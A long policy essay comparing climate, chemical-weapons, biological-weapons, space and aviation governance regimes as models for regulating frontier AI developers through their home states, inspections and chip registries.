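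Emissions from international flights and voyages are hard to assign to national totals, and the Kyoto Protocol left them to two UN agencies. The EU acted on its own in 2012, adding flights to and from its airports to its emissions trading system. Other governments objected, and the US Congress authorised the transportation secretary to forbid American airlines to comply. In 2013 the EU limited the rule to flights within Europe while the UN's aviation agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), worked on a global scheme.

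ICAO adopted that scheme, known as CORSIA, in 2016. Airlines can keep emitting but must buy credits for emissions above a baseline, now 85 percent of the 2019 level. If a tenth of all emissions on the covered routes is above the baseline, each airline must currently offset a tenth of its own emissions on those routes, even if it has not grown. Each airline reports to its home state, which is responsible for enforcement. States could choose whether to take part until the end of 2026, and from 2027 the scheme is compulsory for most countries with large aviation industries.

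The International Maritime Organization (IMO) came close to adopting a stricter rule for ships. In April 2025 its members approved a draft, the Net-Zero Framework, which combined a fuel standard that tightens over time with a charge on emissions above the limit. The charge would start at $100 or $380 a tonne, depending on how far a ship missed the standard. The framework would apply to ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which account for over 85 percent of shipping emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

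Governments have still not adopted the IMO's Net-Zero Framework, which includes a charge on shipping emissions. The United States threatened countries that supported the charge with sanctions and visa restrictions, and in October 2025 members voted for a Saudi motion to delay the decision by a year. In March 2026 Washington asked the IMO to drop the framework, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The draft survived that spring's meeting, but Head Topics' *IMO delays global shipping emissions fee decision until next year* (2026) reports that in December members postponed the decision again, to 2027.

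Much of the industry wanted the rule. Ship & Bunker's *87 Maritime Firms Call for IMO Net-Zero Framework Adoption in 2026* (2026) describes a joint appeal by shipping companies, ports, fuel producers and technology developers. Some of the signatories hope to sell the cleaner fuels, so their support is unsurprising. German shipowners already face similar rules in the EU and Britain and wanted their competitors to face them too, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026). The same report quotes a German environmental observer who listed Panama and Liberia among the opponents. Both countries earn money by registering foreign-owned ships.

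The IMO's pollution convention has ports apply its standards to every ship that visits, including ships registered in countries that never joined. This makes it harder for shipowners to escape the rules by re-registering a ship in another country, which they can do fairly easily.

### Counting emissions by producer

National accounts assign emissions to the country where the fuel is burned. Carbon Majors, a database run by the think tank InfluenceMap, assigns them to the company that extracted the fuel. Its January 2026 edition traced half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2024 to 32 companies, down from 36 a year earlier. States controlled 17 of the 20 largest producers. An earlier edition put Shell's share of global emissions since 1854 at 2.1 percent, according to TRT World's *Dutch appeals court overturns landmark climate ruling against Shell* (2024).

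Carbon Majors calculates these figures by multiplying each company's output of coal, oil and gas by the carbon that each fuel typically releases. The figures show that a few dozen boards and ministries decide how much of the world's fossil carbon is sold. They are much less useful for assigning blame, because a tonne assigned to Shell may also be counted by the power station that burned the gas, and a government licensed the well. They also don't show whether another producer would have sold the same fuel if Shell had not.

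Claimants have nonetheless tried to make companies pay according to these shares. A Peruvian farmer, Saúl Luciano Lliuya, asked the German power company RWE to pay 0.47 percent of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial flood, a figure from an early version of the data. In 2025 a court in Hamm rejected his claim because it put the risk to his house at about one percent. But the judges accepted that a company like RWE can be liable for climate damage in proportion to its emissions, as the Dutch article *De doorwerking van internationaal recht in klimaatzaken tegen bedrijven* points out.

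### What courts have asked of states and of Shell

The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2025 concerns states. It is not binding, but it reads the climate treaties more strictly than usual. The court held that a party's pledge under the Paris Agreement must reflect its highest possible ambition, so a party cannot pledge whatever it likes. It also held that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty, requires them to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. That duty would still apply to the United States after its withdrawal.

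A government's own failure to regulate an oil company could be enough for a claim, and the claimant need not show that the government directed the company. The judges said this failure could include granting exploration licences or subsidies for fossil fuels.

National courts can use similar reasoning to strike down a permit that a company depends on. In November 2026, Norway's Supreme Court ruled that the government had unlawfully approved three offshore oil and gas fields because officials had not considered the emissions from burning the fuel abroad (Drugmand 2026, *Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields*). The companies lost their permits even though they had not broken any climate treaty.

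The Dutch environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell directly. In 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered the company to cut its emissions by 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030. The order included emissions from customers burning Shell's products, which make up about 95 percent of the emissions Shell reports. The judges based the order on the standard of care in Dutch civil law, under which a person or company can be liable for conduct that no statute forbids.

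The appeal court cancelled the order against Shell in November 2024. It agreed with Milieudefensie that large emitters have their own duty to help meet the Paris goals, even where no regulation requires it, and that this duty covers their customers' emissions. For the emissions from Shell's own operations and the energy it buys, the court saw no need for an order because Shell already had a slightly stricter target than the one Milieudefensie wanted. By the end of 2023, Shell had cut these emissions by 31 percent from 2016 levels. Voluntary corporate climate pledges have a mixed record overall, and the banks' net-zero alliance has collapsed since the ruling.

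The judges could not settle on a percentage by which Shell should cut its customers' emissions. The global average cut of 45 percent did not fit a company that sells no coal. If Shell sold gas to a factory that had been burning someone else's coal, the emissions attributed to Shell would rise, while global emissions could fall. Estimates for oil and gas alone also varied. Even in Milieudefensie's own recalculation, the necessary cut ranged from 28.5 to 51.7 percent for oil and from 30.1 to 50.5 percent for gas.

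The judges also doubted that an order would reduce emissions. About two-thirds of the customer emissions that Shell reports come from fuel it buys from others and resells. Shell could comply by giving up some of that trade, but another trader would take it over. Shell's expert pointed to the collapse of the energy trader Enron in 2001, which disrupted the spot oil market for only a few months. The court accepted, however, that rivals would find it harder to replace lost production than lost sales. Columbia Law School's *Milieudefensie v Shell* (2024) interprets the judgment as a hint that new oil and gas fields might be unlawful. Milieudefensie has since brought a second case to stop Shell from opening them.

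The 2024 judgment is still the latest ruling. The Dutch Supreme Court heard the case in May 2026 and should decide in the first half of 2027, according to Alliance News' *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). At the hearing, Shell's lawyer argued that governments should regulate emissions, and that orders against "arbitrarily selected individual companies" are ineffective at best. Milieudefensie argues that the judges in 2024 should have picked a figure from the range of estimates, as Dutch courts did when they ordered the state to cut its emissions by 25 percent (Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak*, 2026).

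Courts elsewhere may go further. In June 2026 a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for its customers' emissions (Euronews, *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions*, 2026). According to Milieudefensie, the judges rejected the argument that an obligation on one company would achieve nothing. The US Supreme Court is considering whether communities in Colorado can sue ExxonMobil and Suncor for climate damage under state law (Donovan, *Big Oil on Trial*, 2026).

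### A Paris Agreement for AI

If the leading AI states signed an agreement modelled on the Paris Agreement, each government would set its own limit and regulate its own firms. The United States might pledge that none of its companies would train a model above a certain size without approval, and China could choose a different limit.

The duty of due diligence would carry over easily to AI, since it already holds governments responsible for failing to regulate private companies. Regulators would also have few companies to watch. Belfield's estimate is five to ten AI developers, far fewer than the 32 producers behind half of one year's emissions. But states control most of the largest fossil fuel producers and could give them orders, whereas the leading American AI companies are private.

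A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a Polish power plant can buy an allowance from a Spanish steelworks without making the climate worse. AI has no equivalent unit. The usual candidate, the size of a training run, measures only the computation used to train a model. Two runs of the same size can produce a system that predicts the weather and one that finds ways into bank networks, and better algorithms let later developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If OpenAI bought Google's unused training allowance, total computing would stay under the cap, but OpenAI could train a more dangerous model than before. A regulator could limit each run separately, as Scher and colleagues propose, but that would give up the flexibility of trading, which makes carbon caps cheaper for industry.

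The penalty would not work well for AI developers either. A power plant that emits too much this year can make up for it next year, but deleting a forbidden model does not help if someone has already stolen a copy or the model has already done serious harm.

A court would probably find it harder to set a limit for OpenAI than the Hague judges did for Shell. Those judges gave up on setting one when the estimates for oil differed by less than a factor of two, whereas *How to Catch a GPU* compares limits that differ by a factor of a thousand. Judges might still find that a developer owes the public some duty of care, but a treaty or statute would have to set the limit.

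Shell's argument that rivals would fill the gap if it cut back also applies to AI, because Chinese developers are only months behind the American ones. The Hague court's distinction between producers and traders weakens this argument slightly, because a developer that trains its own models is more like an oil producer than a reseller. But rivals could replace a halted AI developer much sooner than a halted oil producer, because a new oil field usually takes years to open.

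Companies can also move to avoid regulation. A steelmaker that wants to escape European carbon prices has to build or buy a steelworks elsewhere, whereas an American AI developer can rent a data centre abroad. American law could still apply to the developer unless it also moved its headquarters and incorporation. Shell moved its headquarters from The Hague to London within a year of losing in the district court, but it said it mainly wanted a simpler share structure, and the Dutch courts kept the case.

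The EU's carbon border levy reduces steelmakers' incentive to leave the EU because steel made abroad has to pass through customs. An AI model that runs on foreign servers reaches its users over the internet instead, so a government would have to check what the developer did before letting it sell. Port inspections of ships suggest this could work if enough large markets did it, since a developer might give up a home country with lax rules more readily than its customers in Europe or the United States.

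The Paris Agreement can do some good even with weak pledges, because every tonne of emissions a country cuts helps a little. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that the world would still warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C if every country met its current pledge, which is bad but better than with no pledges. Some AI harms might work the same way. If the United States made its companies do more to prevent fraud, there would be less fraud even if China did nothing. If the main danger is a single system that nobody can control, strict pledges by some countries would achieve much less, because the system could still come from the leading state with the weakest pledge.

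## The chemical weapons ban, which was built to inspect private industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons and sends international inspectors into commercial factories to check that nobody is making them. It took effect in 1997 and now has 193 parties. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Like the nuclear and climate treaties, the convention binds only states. But its drafters knew that companies owned most of the plants they were worried about, and chemical producers helped work out the rules.

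### Why negotiators needed the chemical industry

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol goes into inks and dyes, and one simple reaction turns it into mustard gas. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. A pesticide factory has much of the equipment needed to make nerve agents. If the treaty had only required armies to destroy their stockpiles, a government could have ordered new weapons from a civilian plant.

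Companies had also helped to spread the weapons. The West German firm Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a plant at Rabta that Libya described as a pharmaceutical factory. Vrije Universiteit Brussel and GRIP's *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (1991) treats the 1989 crisis over Rabta as a sign of how alarming the problem had become. That July, a British minister told Parliament that a complete ban would include checks that industry was not producing chemical weapons (Hansard, 1989).

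Negotiators had struggled through the 1980s to separate weapons chemicals from industrial ones and to find a workable way of checking compliance, as Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* recounts. Some governments tried out inspections in working plants. The archive CBW Events lists, for example, a paper Australia submitted in 1986 on a trial inspection in its chemical industry. Through the trials, companies got an idea of what inspectors would ask for, and negotiators saw how much they could check without learning a plant's secrets.

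In September 1989 Australia brought governments and chemical producers together in Canberra. Representatives of 95 percent of the world's chemical producers pledged to help achieve a ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Producers had previously disagreed about inspections, largely because they feared exposing their industrial secrets. Developing countries were the last to agree because they worried that a ban would hold back their economies.

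The industry had several reasons to support the treaty. Few companies sold anything that it would ban outright, and Rabta had shown how much one supplier could damage the reputation of the rest. Companies could also argue for reporting thresholds and secrecy rules they could accept if they took part. Trade became a stronger reason later. The convention's preamble, reproduced in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC*, makes free trade in chemicals one of its aims, but the convention restricts trade with countries that stay out. In 1997, when the US Senate was deciding whether to approve the convention, the American industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost its members around $600 million a year in exports.

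### From a company's records to an inspector's visit

Article VI of the convention, which covers civilian chemistry, lets every party make and use toxic chemicals for purposes the convention does not prohibit (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Article VI*). Each party must ensure that everyone on its territory, including companies, keeps to those purposes.

Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers poisons that are on no list. In 2026 five European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died from epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also make in a laboratory. The OPCW's director-general replied that the ban covers the use of any toxic chemical to kill people, whatever its origin.

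Lists are still needed to decide which companies must report. The convention has three, called schedules, plus a catch-all category for other organic chemicals. The thresholds below are for a year's production, and the inspection figures come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026):

| Category | Example | Report above | Routine inspection above | Inspections in 2025 |
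|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and close precursors with little civilian use | Sarin | 100 grams, for research or medicine | Any reported site | 11 |
| Schedule 2: precursors and toxic chemicals with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne (less for a few chemicals) | 10 tonnes (less for a few chemicals) | 49 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
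| Other organic chemicals | Acetone | 200 tonnes (30 for some types) | 200 tonnes | 130 |

Suppose a British company expects to make 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2027. It gives its forecast to the British government, which must pass it to the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins. The government has 90 days after the year ends to report what the company made, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

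The company reports to a national authority set up by its state, not directly to the OPCW. This authority is the only body entitled to share information with the organisation's staff, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025). India's proposed authority would also check that companies' declarations were accurate and complete, according to a text on Indian Kanoon.

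At 50 tonnes, the British plant is well above the inspection threshold. Inspectors must give at least 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours. They compare the company's records with its equipment and stocks, and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They can take samples, but the OPCW planned only six sampling missions for 2025, so inspectors mostly rely on documents and what they can see. Plants in the Schedule 3 and catch-all categories get 120 hours' notice, and inspectors can stay for no more than 24 hours.

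The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. It used to aim for 241 a year but cut back during the COVID-19 pandemic. It planned 210 for 2026, although its director-general warned in March that poor security and rising travel costs might make that impossible. The British government has since welcomed a return to 241 in the 2027 budget (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Several thousand plants in the catch-all category are open to inspection, so many will go decades without a visit.

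By November 2025, nearly three decades after the convention took effect, 131 parties had passed comprehensive laws to apply it. The other 62 still had partial laws or none, which may leave some factory owners there free to ignore the reporting rules.

### How a factory keeps its secrets

A competitor who saw the right valve settings could copy a process that a chemical company may have spent years perfecting. Article VI therefore requires inspectors to avoid "undue intrusion", and a separate annex protects the confidential information they collect. Under American law, inspectors also cannot look at a company's research, pricing or patent data unless the convention requires it, and samples cannot go to a laboratory outside the United States.

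The convention goes furthest in its rules on managed access, which let inspectors answer their question while the site's owner shields unrelated secrets. These rules apply to challenge inspections, in which one party demands a search of a site in another party's territory, whether or not anyone has declared it. The host state may:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover displays and equipment;
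- log off computers;
- limit chemical tests to whether a listed substance is present;
- have inspectors choose a sample of rooms at random, so that they do not see everything.

If the host hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item is unrelated to chemical weapons. For example, a company might cover a reactor's control panel but let inspectors test the residue in its pipes.

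A challenge inspection can begin within 12 hours of notice, and the host state cannot refuse it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). No state is known to have requested one, so the evidence that inspectors can protect secrets comes mainly from routine visits and practice exercises. After the first few years, the Australian government reported that inspectors had done their job in its plants without exposing confidential information (DFAT, *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia*). This is encouraging, but it is a host government's view of friendly visits.

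### When an American company refuses entry

The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the legal scholar Ronald Rotunda argued that it faced important objections under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* raised the same difficulty and pointed out that an international body would choose the sites and conduct the searches.

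The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had already found the inspections constitutional in *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons Inspection Regime* (1996). Its reason was that, except in emergencies, the government would first need the owner's consent or a warrant. The office relied on Supreme Court decisions that give business premises less privacy than homes. Under those decisions, a judge can issue an administrative warrant without evidence that the company has done anything wrong, as long as the government chose the site by reasonable standards.

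Congress wrote this approach into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 22*. The government must first ask for consent, which the owner can refuse "for any reason or no reason". For a routine inspection, it then applies for an administrative warrant. The judge must issue one promptly if the government's sworn statement shows, among other things, that:

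- the plant has to report under the convention and is subject to routine inspection;
- the OPCW followed the proper selection procedure, which for Schedule 3 and catch-all plants means a weighted random draw;
- the plant has not already had more than one routine inspection that year, unless it handles Schedule 1 chemicals.

Once a warrant is issued, keeping the inspectors out is illegal. The act set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation, and each day of refusal counts as a separate violation. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily afford those penalties, but anyone who knowingly refuses can also go to prison for up to a year.

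Challenge inspections are harder for the government to enforce. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. A foreign government's suspicion might not be enough. The convention partly allows for this by letting a host state take account of its constitutional limits on searches when it decides how much access to give.

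The president can also refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention has no matching exception, so a president could follow American law and still put the United States in breach. The same exception would make inspections under an AI treaty easy to block, because American military agencies use some of the leading companies' models and a president could plausibly call those companies' data centres sensitive.

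Routine warrants would be easier to copy. Congress could make every data centre above a certain size subject to inspection, with sites chosen at random, so a judge could issue a warrant without evidence against any particular company.

### The failed biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol to add verification. By 2001 the draft required states to declare certain laboratories and vaccine plants, accept a limited number of randomly chosen visits, and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft that July, and the talks collapsed.

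American drug companies strongly objected to the visits. A drug maker's most valuable secret may be a living microbe, and an inspector's swab could pick up enough of it to grow a copy. Companies also worried about false accusations, because some dangerous microbes occur naturally and ordinary fermenters can grow them. A suspicious finding might harm a firm's reputation before anyone could explain it. Visitors might also interrupt sterile production. The industry was more willing to accept investigations of specific allegations than random visits to companies nobody suspected.

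The US government had other reasons too. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and business secrets at risk. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria and clean up before inspectors arrive, whereas a chemical arsenal usually takes tonnes of material. Visits might also have exposed American research on defences against germ weapons. Weeks after the rejection, the New York Times revealed secret projects that included a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. Some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen export controls, which Washington opposed. The Bush administration was sceptical of several other international agreements and had turned against the Kyoto Protocol a few months earlier.

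Concern about proprietary information, to which Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection, was only one of the reasons the US government gave. Britain and Germany also had large drug industries, and both supported the protocol. Negotiators had already weakened the visits to satisfy American objections, and the United States rejected the draft anyway. Its doubts about catching cheats and its wish to protect defence research would probably have been enough on their own. But drug companies could have made the protocol harder to reject by campaigning for it, as chemical producers had campaigned for the chemical weapons treaty in 1997.

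### An inspector in an AI data centre

AI may make chemical weapons easier to design, but the OPCW has no authority over AI companies. Sofi (2026) objects in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the organisation cannot make a private company in San Francisco submit its safety tests for outside review. The OPCW could not force its way into a chemical plant there either. The US government would have to get a warrant, which it can do because a treaty and a statute cover chemical plants. Inspecting AI developers in the same way would require a treaty and a statute that cover them.

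*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of its models for limiting the size of training runs. It proposes a global register of chips and reviews of the logs that record how companies use them. An inspector enforcing such a limit would need to know how many chips a data centre held, how much power they drew, and which chips had worked together on one job and for how long. The inspector would also need a way to tell whether a large job had trained a new model or answered customers' questions.

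The size of a run is easy to estimate from those records:

*operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds*

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They would exceed the strict limit of 10²⁴ operations proposed by Scher and colleagues in about three days, and a limit of 10²⁵ in about 29 days. Most chemical plants receive 120 hours' notice of an inspection. With the same notice, an AI developer could start and finish a run that broke the stricter limit before the inspectors arrived. Inspectors would have to rely on records that the company could not alter, or monitor the chips continuously. Continuous monitoring is more realistic for AI than for chemicals, because there are far fewer large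 AI data centres than chemical plants.

Managed access would have to protect at least three kinds of secret. The most valuable are the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone who copies them has the finished product. In this respect, a data centre is more like a drug company with a valuable microbe than like a chemical plant. To protect the weights, inspectors could leave their own storage devices outside and watch the company run any tests on its own machines.

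Training methods are harder to hide, because the logs that show the size of a training run may also show how the company trained the model. One proposal is to repeat randomly chosen parts of the training on a sealed computer that both sides trust, and to tell inspectors only whether the results match. Customer data should be the easiest to protect, because inspectors rarely need to read conversations to confirm that the chips were serving customers.

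Some of the chemical weapons rules would not work for AI. They let a host log off its computers during an inspection, but at an AI company the computers are what inspectors would need to see. A laboratory can identify sarin in a sample without the company's help, but nobody can reliably work out from a model's weights alone how much computation went into training it. Inspectors of AI companies would therefore depend more on the company's own records, at least until chips can keep trustworthy records themselves.

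The two industries also have very different amounts to lose. Chemical companies had to accept paperwork and occasional inspections, but they lost few sales because they had almost no customers for sarin. If the convention had tightly capped phosgene, plastics manufacturers would have lost sales, and the producers in Canberra would probably not have backed it.

An AI treaty could resemble the real convention if it required developers only to stop their models from helping people make nerve agents. Companies would lose little business, and some already work on this. Sofi describes an Anthropic job advertisement for a specialist to assess and reduce the risk that its models help with chemical weapons. A limit on training would be more like the phosgene cap. Managed access might ease developers' fears about exposing secrets, but it would not replace the income they lost to the limit.

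## The case for governing AI companies through their home states

No chemical company signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, but American factories still have to admit its inspectors. AI could be governed in a similar way. If a few governments agreed on limits and enforced them under national law, OpenAI and Alibaba would not need to sign the agreement.

AI companies may be easier for their home states to govern than companies in most industries. The EU's carbon market covers thousands of installations, whereas Belfield thinks AI rules would need to reach only a handful of companies. Their home states already have courts, police and tax inspectors with authority over them, and large data centres take a long time to move. The companies also rely on advanced chips from very few suppliers, so a government can stop a disobedient developer from growing by restricting its chip supply, without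 entering its offices.

A duty on the state also covers companies that nobody has founded yet. Suppose five developers pledged not to train above a limit, and some of their engineers left to start a sixth company, which the pledge would not bind. If the United States had the duty instead, the law it passed to meet that duty would apply to the new company from its first day.

### Government responsibility for private spaceflight

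In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states should operate in outer space. The United States refused because it wanted to allow companies such as AT&T, whose Telstar satellite went into orbit that July. The two governments eventually agreed that companies could operate in space if a state took responsibility for them, and this compromise became Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

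Article VI makes each party internationally responsible for its "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a company carries them out. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", so a government must keep supervising a company after licensing its satellite. Many space lawyers read the article to mean that a company's breach of the treaty counts as the state's own, even if the state supervised the company carefully. Others see mainly a duty to supervise.

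Governments also have a financial reason to supervise. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. Any state that launches an object, arranges its launch, or hosts the launch on its territory or at its facility counts as a launching state, so several states can be liable for the same satellite. Governments often pass some of this risk on to companies. American launch licences, for example, require insurance against third-party claims.

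A similar rule for AI would help with the Californian developer that trains a model in the Gulf. The United States would be responsible for the company and the host country for the data centre, so both would have reason to check what happened there. The United States, China and the United Arab Emirates have all accepted Article VI for satellites. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced penalties for companies that try to build data centres abroad. These may also reduce the problem, though an American developer might still rent a data centre that a foreign firm had built.

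The case of Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, shows what can happen when a company disobeys its home state. In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, refused Swarm permission to launch four very small satellites because it doubted they could be tracked. Swarm launched them anyway the next month on an Indian rocket. The FCC fined the company $900,000, and in 2019 it licensed Swarm to operate 150 satellites.

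The four satellites did no damage, so the penalty may have been enough. The same penalty would be far too small for a frontier AI developer that had trained a forbidden model. Article VI leaves penalties to each government, and a government that wanted its industry to succeed might choose light ones. An AI version would need to set a minimum penalty, such as deleting the model and barring the company from buying advanced chips.

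### Certifying governments instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different way to put pressure on governments, called jurisdictional certification. A new International AI Organization would certify states rather than firms or individual models, and each state would deal with its own companies. To get a certificate, a state would have to show that its laws and regulators met agreed minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.

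Certified states would ban imports from an uncertified state if the goods had AI anywhere in their supply chain, and they could also refuse to sell it inputs such as specialised chips. A state might have to apply both restrictions to keep its own certificate, which would make it harder for one government to profit by trading with a country that the others had cut off.

The ban on exports seems easier to enforce than the ban on imports. Customs officers can count chips in a crate, but they cannot tell by looking at a car whether its designers used an unlicensed model. They would need records from the manufacturer and probably its suppliers.

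The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and finance, and aviation is the clearest precedent. ICAO audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses ICAO's standards to decide which countries' airlines can expand in the American market. In May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico because of failings at its aviation authority. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones, and American airlines could not sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names. Mexico changed its aviation law and got its rating back in September 2023. The downgrade hurt every Mexican airline, including any that were safe, so they all had a reason to want a better regulator.

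The precedent in finance is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering. Officials from other countries review each state's laws and enforcement. The FATF puts states with serious gaps on a public "grey list" as a warning to banks. It is not based on a treaty, but economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a listing cuts the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. The United Arab Emirates was on the list from 2022 to 2024 and left after tightening its enforcement.

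The FATF has been much more lenient with the United States. In 2016 its reviewers gave the country the lowest grade for tracking who really owns American companies, but the FATF never put it on the grey list. Poor tracking makes it easier to launder money through those companies. An AI certifier could easily be as lenient with the country that has the leading developers. If it did refuse a certificate, European governments would have to cut their businesses off from American AI, and Washington would probably retaliate, as it threatened to do over the charge on shipping emissions.

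Home states do sometimes discipline their most valuable firms without foreign pressure. China stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, in 2020 and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the next year. But governments are more likely to do this when a company threatens their authority or their citizens than when the risk falls mostly on foreigners. Certification would matter most when foreigners bear the risk, which is also where the American exception would do harm.

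Certifiers would also have to judge whether a regulator understood the companies it regulated. The FAA was among the most respected aviation regulators when it let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. FAA engineers did not fully understand a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. AI regulators may find it even harder to keep up, because developers can pay specialists far more than governments can and often learn what a model can do only after training it. A certifier could see a strict law and a large staff without noticing that the staff depended on the company for most of what they knew.

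Foreign regulators provided a useful check on the FAA. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and most other countries had grounded it by the time the FAA did, two days after China. Governments could similarly refuse to let a new AI model into their markets if they doubted its home regulator.

### An international agency with control over chips

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, check whether states and companies followed them, and help countries share in the technology's benefits. It would monitor firms and data centres, and might eventually inspect them, while Trager's organisation would check jurisdictions. Belfield describes this as a difference of degree.

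He expected the agency to grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. The institutes would share their results and agree on how best to test for a particular danger, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. The method would become an international standard if each country then wrote it into its own rules. The agency could check whether companies had published the safety policies they promised and were following them. Later it might monitor chips remotely, and after that send auditors into the largest data centres.

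Dividing the work among national institutes would reduce the knowledge gap between regulators and firms. One country's institute could specialise in biology while another studied how models work internally. Governments are also ahead of the companies in some areas, such as security. Belfield cites a RAND standard by which no AI company in 2024 could reliably keep out criminal gangs, and he expects developers to need help from intelligence agencies against foreign spies.

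Belfield thinks companies would have some reason to cooperate. A developer selling in a dozen countries would rather take one set of tests than twelve, and would especially want to avoid repeating an expensive training run to satisfy different rules. But the IAEA needed more than a decade to produce its standard inspection agreement, and Belfield accepts that his own plan for an agency might take years or decades. That may be too slow if AI keeps improving at its recent pace.

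He would back the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement. It copies a rule in Article III of the NPT, under which parties export nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear states only if safeguards apply. Companies could import advanced chips in large quantities only if their state followed the agency's standards and kept track of its advanced chips. If the agency found that a state had stopped complying, exporters would refuse to sell it more chips until it fixed the problem.

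A country cut off from sales could still use the chips it already had, but its developers would soon fall behind because better chips come out so often. The agreement would also not affect ordinary electronics. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than one percent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

The chip agreement would begin with a registry that recorded every sale and transfer. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start one: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors would then pick chips from the registry at random and check that they were where the owner claimed. The chance of catching a large theft depends on how many chips are missing:

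*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)ⁿ*

Here *n* is the number of chips inspected. Suppose the registry lists three million chips with the performance of an Nvidia H100. At 40 percent of full speed, a smuggler would need about 32,000 of them to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If these were missing from the registered data centres, inspectors who checked 300 random chips would have a 96 percent chance of noticing. For a run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, the smuggler would need only about 320 chips, and the chance of noticing would fall to 3 percent. Random checks therefore suit Belfield's focus on the largest runs, but a much lower limit would require far more inspections.

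An inspector could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a cryptographic challenge like the one Belfield suggests for spotting undeclared training runs. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answered within 10 milliseconds would have to be within 1,500 kilometres of the inspector. Someone could make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but not nearer, unless they had extracted its secret code and given it to another machine.

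The chip agreement might have little effect on China, because a threat to withhold chips is weaker if Chinese firms are already buying few of them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that these firms had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could buy under American licences, because China was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He also said that China was probably still "many years behind", and Belfield wrote in 2024 that its domestic chip industry was years or even decades behind. Belfield thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China, and suggested that these allies might also build frontier AI together.

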